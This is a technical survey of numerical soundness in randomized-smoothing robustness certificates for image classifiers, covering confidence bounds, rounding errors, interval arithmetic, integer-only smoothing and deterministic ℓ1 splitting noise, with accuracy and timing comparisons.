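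Software usually finds p by solving an equivalent problem. As a function of p, the sum is the distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, so the bound is the α-quantile of that distribution, the value below which a beta variable falls with probability α.

The public smoothing code computes p with the statsmodels function proportion_confint and Φ⁻¹ with SciPy. *Source code for statsmodels.stats.proportion* (Perktold, 2013) shows that the function offers six methods. The one named "beta" is Clopper–Pearson, and it calls SciPy's beta quantile. By default the function computes a two-sided interval with α/2 on each side, so the smoothing code passes 2α to get a one-sided bound at α.

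Current versions also have a one-sided option, which is easy to misuse. The setting "smaller" gives the lower bound, while "larger" sets the lower bound to 0. An issuer who switches to this option must pass α, because passing 2α would double the failure probability.

The function's default method, "normal", subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the observed share. For a unanimous vote, the estimated standard error is 0, so the bound is 1 and the certified radius is infinite. With 99,990 votes out of 100,000, this method gives a bound of 0.99980, compared with 0.99976 for Clopper–Pearson. If the true share were just below 0.99980, a count of at least 99,990 would occur with probability 0.012, twelve times the usual α.

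### Unsound intervals in statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an event, such as a system failure, by running many random simulations. Each simulation either produces the event or doesn't, so the statistical problem is the same as counting votes for class A.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) found that many statistical model checking tools use intervals that miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows. The usual cause is reliance on the central limit theorem, which is only an approximation for a finite number of runs. An interval based on it may reach the stated confidence on average over all possible true probabilities but fall below it for some of them. In an example with 50 runs and 90% confidence, the "normal" interval had coverage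 below 90% for many true probabilities, while the Clopper–Pearson interval never did.

A more careful approximation, the Wilson interval with continuity correction, still falls short when the confidence level is high and the true probability is close to 0 or 1, which are the conditions that produce the largest smoothing certificates.

Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson, but only if the number of runs doesn't depend on the results. A tool that recomputes the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson.

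New formulas need checking too. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) could not determine how one published bound was derived or whether it is correct. They also proved that another group's new method was a weaker version of Clopper–Pearson. Budde and colleagues corrected their own paper because the conference version had two inequalities reversed.

### Where rounding enters

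Even with the right method, the library returns only an approximate root. According to SciPy, its inverse of the incomplete beta function (the beta distribution function) calls a routine from Boost, a collection of C++ libraries. *Updates for the incomplete beta functions in scipy.special* proposed the switch from Cephes, the older library SciPy used before. The same votes can therefore give slightly different bounds under different versions of SciPy.

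A root-finding routine normally stops when it is close enough to the root, on either side. For a certificate, it is safe to stop slightly below the root but not slightly above it. On the SciPy developers' mailing list, van Foreest (2012, *scipy.stats*) discussed an example in which the general root-finder brentq returned about −10⁻¹² for a positive root. He considered this within numerical accuracy, which is reasonable for a general-purpose library.

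Perktold's code guards against this problem only in the two-sided "binom_test" method, which uses brentq and then checks whether the result is on the safe side. If it isn't, the code searches again by bisection and keeps only a point that passes. The "beta" method, which smoothing uses, has no such check.

Rounding can also push one of Boost's starting estimates, which should lie between 0 and 1, just outside that range. A comment in the source code describes this problem, and the code moves the estimate back. SciPy users have reported more serious failures of these functions, but with parameters as large as 10¹¹ and 10¹³, whereas smoothing uses parameters of about 100,000.

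Storing p also loses digits. For a unanimous vote, 1 − p is about 0.00007. Double-precision numbers near that value are about 10⁻²⁰ apart, while those just below 1 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so storing 1 − p would keep roughly four more digits. Boost's *The Incomplete Beta Function Inverses* lists a version of the routine with an extra output for 1 − p, but statsmodels returns only p. An issuer can instead compute 1 − p directly as the (1 − α)-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters n − k + 1 and k, then apply SciPy's inverse for the upper tail.

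The inverse normal function then magnifies any error in p by a factor of about 3,600σ at p = 0.99993. The table shows the largest error from rounding p to the nearest number in each format. These figures are calculated for a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies, not measured.

| Format | Gap between numbers just below 1 | Largest error in the radius | Failure probability still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
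| Half precision | 0.0005 | Infinite | None |
| Single precision | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁴σ | 0.001003 |
| Double precision | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 2 × 10⁻¹³σ | 0.001 + 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If the library's root is off by a few more units in the last digit, the double-precision error grows to about 10⁻¹²σ. In half precision, every p above about 0.99976 rounds to 1, so any radius above 3.49σ becomes infinite.

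The last column shows an overestimate of p as an equivalent increase in α. If the program uses p + dp instead of p, and the true share is just below p + dp, the probability of a unanimous vote is about (p + dp)ⁿ ≈ α(1 + n·dp). With double precision, the increase is negligible.

Nobody has clearly traced a published false smoothing certificate to the calculation of the confidence bound or the radius. The counterexamples from Voráček and Hein exploit the addition of noise. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) reported attacks on smoothing and suspected that rounding in the radius made them possible, but their test didn't rule out sampling error.

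The published sound procedure, by Voráček and Hein, replaces the sampler but still computes the confidence bound and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) in the ordinary way, so either could be rounded up.

### Check the answer, then round down

The issuer doesn't need a better root-finder. Checking a proposed p only requires evaluating the binomial sum, and checking a proposed radius only requires evaluating Φ. The library can therefore supply the proposals, and a short program can test them:

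1. Take the library's value of p as a proposal.
2. Compute an upper bound on the probability of k or more votes when the true share is p. If this bound is above α, lower p slightly and repeat.
3. If the accepted p is above 1/2, take the library's value of σΦ⁻¹(p) as a proposal for R. Otherwise abstain.
4. Compute an upper bound on Φ(R/σ). If it is above p, lower R slightly and repeat.
5. Round R down whenever the program stores, prints or converts it.

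An accepted p is never above the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, because the probability in step 2 increases with p. An accepted R is never above σΦ⁻¹(p), because Φ is also increasing. Lowering either number more than necessary weakens the certificate but does not make it false.

The table shows the method for two counts, with n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The proposals have few digits to make the checks easy to follow.

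| Votes for A | Proposal | Result of the check | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,000 | p = 0.98899 | Binomial tail 0.001007 | 0.001 | Lower p |
| 99,000 | p = 0.98898 | Binomial tail 0.00091 | 0.001 | Accept |
| 99,000 | R = 2.2897σ | Φ(R/σ) = 0.9889806 | 0.98898 | Lower R |
| 99,000 | R = 2.2896σ | Φ(R/σ) = 0.9889777 | 0.98898 | Accept |
| 100,000 | p = 0.999930925 | pⁿ = 0.00100002 | 0.001 | Lower p |
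| 100,000 | p = 0.999930924 | pⁿ = 0.00099992 | 0.001 | Accept |
| 100,000 | R = 3.8115σ | Φ(R/σ) = 0.999930937 | 0.999930924 | Lower R |
| 100,000 | R = 3.8114σ | Φ(R/σ) = 0.999930909 | 0.999930924 | Accept |

Ordinary rounding to the nearest digit would produce all four rejected proposals. For 99,000 votes, the exact radius is about 2.2900σ, so the check reduces the radius by 0.0004σ, almost entirely because p has only five digits. With proposals in full double precision, the reduction would be too small to see in any published result.

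For the unanimous vote, a program can do the first check exactly with rational arithmetic. The proposal is the fraction 999,930,924/10⁹, so the program only has to compare two whole numbers of about 900,000 digits. The program should store α as 1/1000, because the double-precision number closest to 0.001 is slightly larger than 0.001.

For 99,000 votes, the sum has 1,001 terms. All of them are positive, and each follows from the previous one:

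next term = current term × (n − j)/(j + 1) × p/(1 − p).

A program can use directed rounding to compute an upper bound on the sum. It rounds up every product and sum, and rounds down the divisor 1 − p. Nothing cancels, so the rounding errors stay small. Φ involves an integral that rational arithmetic can't evaluate exactly, so the second check needs interval arithmetic. Arb, the library that Haney and colleagues used for noise sampling, can do this.

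R/σ depends only on k, n and α. An issuer who always uses 100,000 copies and α = 0.001 can therefore check R/σ once for each of the fewer than 50,000 counts that lead to a certificate, then look up the results. The final multiplication must use the same σ as the sampler. This is easy for σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1, which are exact in binary, but 0.12 is not, so the sampler's table and the radius should both be computed from the same fraction.

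Rounding the radius for printing can cause a much larger error than calculating it. With σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote supports a radius of about 1.9057. A results file that rounds to three significant digits would show 1.91, and a certificate with that radius could be false with probability up to about 0.00126. The file should round down to 1.90. Voráček and Hein give the radius for a unanimous vote at σ = 1 as 3.8115, which is fine as a description but, as the table shows, slightly too large for a certificate.

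### The theorem on interval arithmetic

Jin and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic makes this kind of calculation safe in general. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with lower and upper limits guaranteed to enclose the true value. After each operation, the computer rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Dividing 1 by 3, for example, gives two neighbouring floating-point numbers with 1/3 between them.

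Their theorem applies to any certification method that is sound in exact arithmetic, provided every operation in it has an interval version whose result always contains the exact answer. If the computer runs the whole method on intervals and reports the lower limit of the radius, the certificate is sound. The proof goes through the operations in order and shows that if the intervals going into an operation contain the exact values, so does the interval coming out.

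Jin and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers, which return the sign of wᵀx + b. The exact certified radius is the distance to the boundary, |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖, so any overestimate creates a false certificate. For each number of dimensions up to 100, they generated 10,000 random classifiers, each with one random point. They moved each point towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tried many small changes to the last digits of that movement.

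In higher dimensions, the attack found a false certificate for about half of the classifiers, even though the errors were only around 10⁻¹⁵. Ordinary rounding makes the radius too large about half the time, so this is close to the highest success rate any attack could achieve. The success rate was about 5% under a stricter test, which required a guaranteed upper bound on the perturbation's length to be within the radius. Computing the radius with an interval arithmetic library reduced both rates to 0%.

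Subtracting a small fixed margin from every radius isn't a general solution. For one family of linear classifiers with inputs of 3.3 billion, the rounding error grew with the number of dimensions and reached about 1,000. In smoothing, the last two steps don't involve the image or the network, so their errors can't grow this way. A fixed margin could work there, but only if someone proved a limit on the libraries' errors. Checking the result doesn't require such a proof.

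The theorem covers everything in CERTIFY after the vote count, because the binomial sum and Φ both have interval versions, but it doesn't make the sampling step sound in practice. If each noisy pixel were known only to lie in an interval, the issuer would have to prove that F returns A on a whole box of possible images, which is as impractical for deep networks as the first of the two partial repairs. The threshold table avoids this by giving F one definite image.

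### A certifier with verified arithmetic

An issuer who wants more assurance can prove that the checking program is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this for Lipschitz certificates in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks a program against a mathematical specification.

Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in an existing Lipschitz certifier. One was a bug in a step that rescales intermediate results, which made the Lipschitz bounds far too small for networks with small weights. To exploit it, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which barely changes what the network computes. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. They found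 adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

Another bug made the certifier accept, at every radius, any output in which all classes had equal scores, although the input then lies exactly on a decision boundary. Only the third flaw came from floating-point arithmetic: the computed Lipschitz bounds were 0 for extremely small weights, so the certifier declared every output robust at any radius. Ordinary programming mistakes are therefore at least as much of a concern as rounding, and a formal proof about the code can rule out both.

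The verified certifier represents numbers as exact fractions and approximates only in the direction that keeps the certificate valid. To compute √x, it starts with an estimate r above the root and repeatedly replaces r with (r + x/r)/2. In exact arithmetic the estimate never drops below the root, so the program can stop at any time with a valid upper bound. When the program shortens long fractions to 16 decimal places, it adds a bound on the resulting error.

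The verified certifier certified only slightly fewer test outputs as robust than the unverified one, with a difference of 0.02 percentage points for handwritten digits and 0.30 points for CIFAR-10. Computing the Lipschitz bounds for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours on a laptop, but this only has to be done once per network. Each output then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify.

Tobler and colleagues note that their proof assumes the neural network uses exact real arithmetic, a gap that Murray later exploited with altered networks. Smoothing doesn't have this gap, and a verified program for its last two steps would be much simpler, since it would only need to bound a binomial sum and a normal probability. The program would still depend on an exact sampler, because a proof about these steps has to assume that the votes came from the right distribution.

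## Integer-only and deterministic smoothing

The threshold table removes floating-point error from the noise, but the network and the last two steps still use floating-point numbers. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, proposed doing the whole certification in integers. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, also removed the random sampling, by using noise with so few possible values that a program can try them all. The proof for the integer method has a gap. The deterministic method is sound, but its radius is an L_1 distance rather than a Euclidean one.

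### Smoothing in integers

Lin and colleagues wanted certification to run on phones and on chips that can only do integer arithmetic. Their method, IntRS, uses a network with 8-bit integer weights and adds integer noise from the discrete Gaussian:

P(n = j) = exp(−j²/2σ²) / Σₕ exp(−h²/2σ²),

where h runs over all the integers. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, had already studied this distribution as a replacement for continuous noise and had given an exact sampler for it.

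The rest follows CERTIFY, except that the program replaces Φ⁻¹ in the radius formula with the quantile function of the discrete Gaussian, Q. Q(p) is the smallest value that the noise stays at or below with probability at least p. The theorem states that if class A has probability at least p and every other class at most p′, the smoothed classifier still returns A after any integer perturbation shorter than

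(σ/2)(Q(p) − Q(p′)).

Q takes only finitely many values on a real device, so the program can look them up in a table.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 61% at radius 0.25, compared with 62% for ordinary smoothing of a full-precision network. With σ = 1, the figures were 35% and 39%. Certifying an image on a desktop processor took 55.8 seconds instead of 194.4. On an iPhone 11, the full-precision version took more than eight minutes per image. Most of the speedup probably comes from the 8-bit network, not from the noise.

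Lin and colleagues considered rounding ordinary Gaussian noise but rejected it because they thought the rounding's effect would be too hard to calculate. Voráček and Hein later avoided that calculation by treating the rounding as part of the classifier.

### Where the proof fails

Voráček and Hein object to a step in the proof that describes the worst case as a half-space with probability exactly p. The half-space's boundary depends on Q(p), and Q is a step function, so two different values of p can give the same half-space, which can't have two different probabilities. They also point out that when σ is 1 grid level, the formula produces only whole-number radii, although the distance between two images can be √2 levels.

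A small counterexample shows that the theorem itself is false. The image has two black pixels, (0, 0), and σ = 1 level. F returns A on a noisy image (z₁, z₂) if z₁ + z₂ ≤ 3 or if the noisy image is (1, 3) or (3, 1), and returns B otherwise.

- At (0, 0), class A gets 99.64% of the votes.
- The noise in one pixel is at most 2 with probability 99.54% and at most 3 with probability 99.99%, so Q(0.9964) = 3 and the certified radius is 3.
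- At (2, 2), which is only 2.83 levels away, class A gets 47.6% of the votes, so the smoothed classifier returns B.

With 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the procedure would issue this false certificate in about 95% of runs. The ordinary formula σΦ⁻¹(p) gives a radius of 2.69, which excludes (2, 2).

Another problem, besides the step function, is that Q describes the noise in a single pixel, while the perturbation changes two. This doesn't matter for exact Gaussian noise, which has the same distribution in every direction. Discrete Gaussian noise lacks this symmetry, so the proof would need the distribution of a weighted sum of noise values for each possible perturbation. *The discrete analogue of the Gaussian* (2024) studies another distribution, for which the sum of two independent draws stays in the same family. That property alone wouldn't repair the proof, because a perturbation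 can change different pixels by different amounts. The paper confusingly uses "discretized" for the version from Canonne and colleagues.

The proof also contains an equation in which A's worst-case share is p both before and after the perturbation. If that were true, no perturbation of any length could change the class.

A correct analysis must allow the worst-case classifier to include only part of a group of equally useful outcomes. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which covers inputs with discrete and continuous parts, starts from such an analysis and treats it as a fractional knapsack problem. In the two-pixel example, the classifier F above is a worst case for a move to (2, 2). It assigns A to every noisy image with a sum of at most 3, and to 41.5% of the probability of a sum of 4.

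The error would probably be small at the noise levels people use on images. With σ = 0.25, or about 64 levels, the quantile of the noise in one pixel differs from the ordinary Gaussian quantile by at most about half a level, or 0.002 on the 0–1 scale. The experiments may not have used Q at all. At σ = 1, the certified accuracy falls from 35% at radius 0.25 to 28% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.75, which couldn't happen if every radius were a multiple of σ. The code must have used a finer grid or the ordinary Φ⁻¹, which appears in the paper's pseudocode. An issuer would need a corrected theorem before relying on either version.

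### Integer arithmetic with a valid proof

An integer-only device can use the threshold table instead of the discrete Gaussian. The table produces noisy pixels using only integer comparisons and additions, and the issuer can store a checked radius for every possible vote count. With an integer-only network, certification then runs entirely in integers and relies on the ordinary theorem. The network may have to reduce several thousand noisy levels to 8 bits, but this step is part of F, so it can't make the certificate false.

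An integer network's sums are also the same in any order as long as nothing overflows, so batch size and hardware can't change them. However, Voráček and Hein note that the integer-only approach doesn't cover some modern architectures, such as transformers.

Newer work shows that a network can use far fewer than 8 bits and keep most of its certified radius. *ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to choose a separate bit width for each layer, with the average certified radius as the reward. On ImageNet with σ = 1, the quantized ResNet-50 had an average radius of 0.916, compared with 0.914 at full precision, and used 1.5% as many bit operations. The average radius of MobileNetV2, a smaller network, fell from 0.846 to 0.774. The search for the ResNet-50 bit widths took 72 hours, but each network needs only one search.

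Yang and colleagues smoothed their networks with ordinary Gaussian noise, so their certificates have the usual problems with sampling and adding it. Their method allows an issuer to use the threshold table instead.

### Noise with few enough values to try them all

Ordinary certificates are probabilistic because the issuer can only sample the smoothed classifier, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes. Levine and Feizi avoid this with "splitting noise", which works on quantized inputs such as images.

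Each pixel gets a threshold halfway between two adjacent levels. The threshold splits the range from 0 to 255 into two intervals, and the noisy pixel is the midpoint of the interval that contains the original value. For example, a pixel of 200 becomes 177.75 with a threshold of 100.5, the midpoint of 100.5 and 255, and 110.25 with a threshold of 220.5. Thresholds can also lie above 255, and the pixel then becomes 127.5 whatever its original value.

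Let N be the number of possible thresholds: 0.5, 1.5, and so on up to N − 0.5. More thresholds mean more noise, because more of them lie above 255. Levine and Feizi describe the noise by σ, the standard deviation of comparable uniform noise. N is 441 for σ = 0.5 and 3,091 for σ = 3.5. (For very low noise, with N below 255, the method splits each pixel's range more than once.)

Levine and Feizi use a single base threshold for the whole image and give each pixel a fixed offset from it, wrapping around at N. The base threshold has only N possible values, so a CIFAR-10 image has N noisy versions, rather than the N³⁰⁷² that independent thresholds for each pixel would give. The program runs F on all N noisy images and counts the votes exactly.

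The offsets keep the noisy images informative. If all pixels had the same threshold and σ were 3.5, 92% of the noisy images would be plain grey.

### Why the certificate is a matter of counting

Changing one pixel by one level moves it across exactly one threshold. Since that pixel has a different threshold in each of the N noisy images, exactly one of them changes. An attacker who changes the pixels by a total of L levels can therefore change at most L noisy images. Each changed image can take one vote from class A and give it to class B, which reduces A's lead by two. Class A therefore still wins if

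votes for A − votes for B > 2L

for every other class B. Suppose N = 441 and the vote is 401 to 40. The lead is 361, so the certificate covers any total change of up to 180 levels, or 0.706 on the 0–1 scale. The attacker could spend this on one pixel or on 180 different ones.

This total is the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Levine and Feizi prove the same result by adding the probabilities that each pixel's noisy value changes. Adding them is valid no matter how the thresholds depend on one another, so a single base threshold is enough.

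Sharing ordinary additive noise between pixels can break the ℓ1 guarantee. Levine and Feizi give an example with two pixels that receive the same uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, and a classifier that checks whether the first noisy pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The shared noise cancels in the difference, so the classifier always returns 1 for (0.8, 0.2) and 0 for (0.6, 0.4). The ℓ1 distance between these inputs is 0.4, so a valid guarantee would allow the vote share to change by at most 0.4, but it changes by 1.

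### Scores and later ℓ1 methods

Levine and Feizi compared their method with the best earlier method for ℓ1 distance, which adds independent uniform noise and takes 100,000 samples. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classified correctly and certified at each radius, with the best noise level and training method chosen for each entry.

| ℓ1 radius | Uniform noise, sampled | Splitting noise, every case |
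|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| 2.0 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| 3.0 | 38.6% | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

At σ = 3.5, certification took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44. At medium noise levels, most of the accuracy gain came from counting every case, which removes the confidence bound. At high noise levels, most of it came from using splitting noise instead of uniform noise. Uniform noise spreads the uninformative values over a wide range that the network must learn to ignore, while splitting noise puts them all at 127.5.

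Other researchers have since improved ℓ1 certificates. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, derived larger radii from the fact that valid image values lie between 0 and 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 78.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0, but it estimates the effect of the noise from a local linear approximation of the network, so the score isn't comparable with an exact count.

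### The rounding that remains

The deterministic method leaves very little room for numerical error. Pixel values lie on whole levels and thresholds on half levels, so a rounding error would have to reach half a level to put a pixel in the wrong interval. The noisy value depends on the original value only through its comparison with the thresholds, so the last digits of the noisy value can't reveal anything else about the original. The radius is half the difference between two integers.

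The method also requires no assumption about random bits. Levine and Feizi generated the offsets with a standard generator and a seed of 0. This would be a poor choice for sampled noise but is harmless here because the proof holds for any offsets. Certification and deployment must use the same offsets. Using two other seeds changed the best certified accuracies by at most 0.65 percentage points.

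Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the class that comes first in a fixed order, and they certify up to and including the stated radius. A lead of exactly 2L is therefore enough for A if A comes before B in that order, but otherwise the lead must exceed 2L.

The main remaining risk is the network, because the counting argument still depends on F being one fixed function. If the deployed hardware changes the labels of m of the noisy copies of x, the radius shrinks by at most m levels. The issuer can find m exactly by rerunning all N copies on that hardware. Averaging the network's scores instead of counting votes would bring back rounding errors in the sum.

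### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Distance | What the issuer must trust | Runs of F per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold table | Euclidean | Random bits, bounds on rounding in the table and the last two steps, and a fixed F | About 100,000 |
| Threshold table with an integer-only network | Euclidean | The same, but a fixed F is easier to guarantee | About 100,000, each cheaper |
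| IntRS, from Lin and colleagues | Euclidean, as claimed | The same, plus a theorem with a counterexample | About 100,000, each cheaper |
| Splitting noise, from Levine and Feizi | ℓ1 | The stored offsets, an integer count and a fixed F | 441 to 3,091 for σ from 0.5 to 3.5 |

All four methods expect inputs on a grid. Splitting noise is the better choice when ℓ1 distance suits the threat, for instance when an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. It is a poor substitute for a Euclidean certificate. An ℓ1 radius of 4.0 allows a total change of 1,020 levels, but an attacker can exceed this by changing 1,021 colour values by one level each, a change with a Euclidean distance of only 0.125.

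Levine and Feizi left open whether their approach extends to other distances. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) extends it to sums of fractional powers of the changes, which are even further from Euclidean distance. The one deterministic Euclidean method that Levine and Feizi cite takes time exponential in the dimension, so it smooths only a low-dimensional layer inside the network. The earlier layers need a separate Lipschitz bound.

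A deployed system with splitting noise must run F on all N noisy images for every prediction, while a sampled vote can use as few as 100. But the deterministic system never abstains, and knowing the noise doesn't help an attacker.

Some other kinds of data also allow exact counts. For graphs, *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) describes a deterministic certificate for smoothing by node deletion. It groups deletions that have the same effect on the network, so the program doesn't have to try each one.

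The threshold table is the better choice for inputs that aren't on a grid. Voráček and Hein suggest rounding such an input to a fine grid, certifying the rounded version, and reducing the radius by the distance the input moved. With 3,072 coordinates and a spacing of 1/1000, that distance is at most 0.028. If the deployed system also rounds its inputs, the issuer must subtract this distance twice, about 0.055 in total. Voráček and Hein also describe a slower method that keeps the full radius by computing separate noise probabilities for every input value. Rounding the noisy values to two levels would reduce this computation to one integral per coordinate.

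Splitting noise handles such inputs badly because small changes add up in ℓ1 distance. Rounding 3,072 coordinates to the nearest 1/255 can move the input by a total of 6.0, more than any radius in the table of scores. A finer grid reduces this movement but requires proportionally more runs of F.

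## What soundness costs in radius, accuracy and time

For ordinary images, replacing the library sampler with the threshold table has almost no effect on accuracy. It also adds almost no time if the issuer reuses the same noise across many images, but generating fresh noise for each image makes certification 3 to 15 times slower. Inputs that don't lie on a grid lose some of their certified radius.

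### Accuracy on ordinary networks

Voráček and Hein compared the two procedures on 18 public networks from Salman and colleagues. Twelve were ResNet-110 networks for CIFAR-10, in three sets of four, with one network in each set for σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The other six were ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, in two sets of three, with one network in each set for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Voráček and Hein chose the networks arbitrarily and did not retrain them for rounded noise. They certified 500 images with each CIFAR-10 network and 1,000 with each ImageNet network. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image for the first CIFAR-10 set and 10,000 for the other four sets.

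The table shows selected certified accuracies, each the share of test images that a procedure classifies correctly and certifies to at least the given radius. A dash marks a radius too large to certify even with a unanimous vote.

| Networks | σ | Procedure | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first set | 0.25 | Sound | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.0% | – | – |
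| | | Standard | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.2% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, first set | 1 | Sound | 51.2% | 44.8% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 18.2% |
| | | Standard | 51.6% | 44.8% | 37.8% | 27.8% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10, second set | 0.5 | Sound | 55.4% | 50.0% | 44.2% | 34.0% | 20.4% |
| | | Standard | 55.6% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 33.8% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet, first set | 0.5 | Sound | 59.7% | 54.9% | 50.9% | 42.8% | 33.0% |
| | | Standard | 59.8% | 54.8% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 32.3% |
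| ImageNet, first set | 1 | Sound | 44.7% | 42.4% | 39.0% | 34.4% | 29.9% |
| | | Standard | 44.7% | 42.4% | 39.0% | 34.4% | 29.7% |

The full results contain 119 such pairs of figures above zero. The sound procedure scores higher in 35, the standard one in 36, and they tie in 48. Only four gaps exceed half a percentage point. The largest, 20.4% against 19.4% in the table, is a difference of five images out of 500.

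All four gaps occur at σ = 0.5, at radii of 1.25 or 1.5, in tests with 10,000 copies. Chance matters a lot under these conditions because a radius of 1.5 is 3σ, and even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies only 3.20σ. An image therefore loses the certificate at 1.5 if more than three copies leave class A. Two runs of the same procedure with different noise would also disagree about some of these images. With 100,000 copies, the largest gap is 0.4 points, or two images.

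These results suggest that ordinary networks don't rely on the last digits of a noisy pixel or on the quirks of a library sampler. Rounding each noisy pixel to a whole level doesn't worsen their performance either. Published certified accuracies for such networks are therefore probably about right.

That doesn't make the standard procedure safe. The comparison covers 18 networks and a fixed set of test images, and a network's output could still depend on the last digits near other images. The totals could also match while individual radii differ. The gap is large on networks built to exploit rounding, such as the one-pixel classifier F_a, whose radius fell from 1.9 to 0.6. An issuer could check a new network by running both procedures, but would then have the sound certificate and not need the standard one.

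Researchers still publish certificates without this protection. For example, *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* recertifies a released CIFAR-10 model, but it describes its confidence statements as holding in real arithmetic and does not claim floating-point soundness.

### Time per image

Voráček and Hein timed both procedures on a single Tesla V100 GPU.

| Procedure | CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | ImageNet, 10,000 copies |
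|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.82 s | 8.65 s |
| Sound, one set of noise for all images | 9.87 s | 8.67 s |
| Sound, the same noise reloaded from files for each image | 10.47 s | 12.36 s |
| Sound, fresh noise for each image | 31.70 s | 129 s |

The fastest sound version draws a batch of noise, runs every test image with it, and then discards it, keeping only the vote counts. Reloading the noise from files is slower but easier to add to existing code. Voráček and Hein did it by changing two lines and adding one class. Both versions require that nobody chose the images or the network after seeing the noise.

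Generating fresh noise takes about 70 to 80 nanoseconds per value in both tests. The CIFAR-10 test uses 307 million noise values, which add 22 seconds, and the ImageNet test uses 1.5 billion, which add 120 seconds. The slowdown is proportionally larger for ImageNet because each image has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, but running the network on it takes only about nine times as long.

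At these rates, a full ImageNet certificate with 100,000 copies would take about 21 minutes with fresh noise, compared with a minute and a half for the standard procedure. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes training a second network to predict certified radii, gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for standard certification of 50,000 ImageNet images. The same slowdown factor would raise that to more than 22,000.

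Drawing fewer copies saves time but reduces the radius. Going from 100,000 copies to 10,000 lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.20σ. The loss is much smaller for less certain predictions, about 0.04σ when class A gets 95% of the votes.

A deployed system needs fresh noise for every prediction. Voting over 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet image would take about 1.3 seconds instead of 0.09. Most of this delay is avoidable because the noise doesn't depend on the image. The system can prepare noise while idle and use each set once.

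The thresholds are computed once for each σ. On one processor core, this took 4 minutes for the 1,020 thresholds in the CIFAR-10 timing test and 6 minutes for the 2,040 in the ImageNet one. Both tests used narrower noise ranges than the accuracy tests. At these speeds, the 3,570 thresholds for k = 1,530 would take 10 to 14 minutes.

The timings don't include generating secure random bits, because Voráček and Hein used PyTorch's ordinary integer generator. With 64 bits per value, 100,000 ImageNet copies require about 120 gigabytes of random bits. An issuer needs this amount once per test set if they reuse the noise, or once per image if they generate fresh noise each time.

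### When the grids don't match

A single table of thresholds works for every pixel value only if the quantizer's grid matches the input's grid. When the grids match, the distance from any pixel value to a boundary between two noisy levels is always a whole number of levels plus a half.

Suppose instead that the input uses multiples of 1/255 and the quantizer uses multiples of 1/256. The distance from the pixel value i/255 to the boundary (m + ½)/256 is

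(255m + 127.5 − 256i) / 65,280.

Now different pixel values almost never share a threshold. Voráček and Hein give the general rule that the number of thresholds grows with the least common multiple of the two grid densities. That multiple is 255 when both densities are 255, but 65,280 when they are 255 and 256. With the usual noise range, the second pair needs about 914,000 thresholds instead of 3,570, and computing them would take roughly two days at the speed above.

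Reuse also saves less computation. The issuer could still keep the same random integers for every image, but would have to look up the noise again for each image because the lookup result now depends on the pixel value.

The solution is to choose a quantizer that suits the input. For example, a 10-bit camera produces multiples of 1/1,023. A quantizer with the same spacing needs 1,023 thresholds per unit of range, while one with the coarser spacing of 1/255 needs 86,955. A coarser quantizer adds no thresholds if its spacing is a whole multiple of the input's, such as 1/51 for an 8-bit image.

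### Inputs that take any value

Some inputs have no grid at all, such as an image that a program has resized in floating-point arithmetic without converting it back to whole levels. If the issuer rounds such an input x to the nearest point x′ on a grid with spacing 1/q, each of the d coordinates moves by at most 1/(2q), so the total distance is at most

‖x − x′‖ ≤ √(d × (1/(2q))²) = √d/(2q).

The issuer subtracts this distance from the radius certified for x′. With q = 1,000, this reduces the radius by at most 0.028 for CIFAR-10 and 0.194 for ImageNet.

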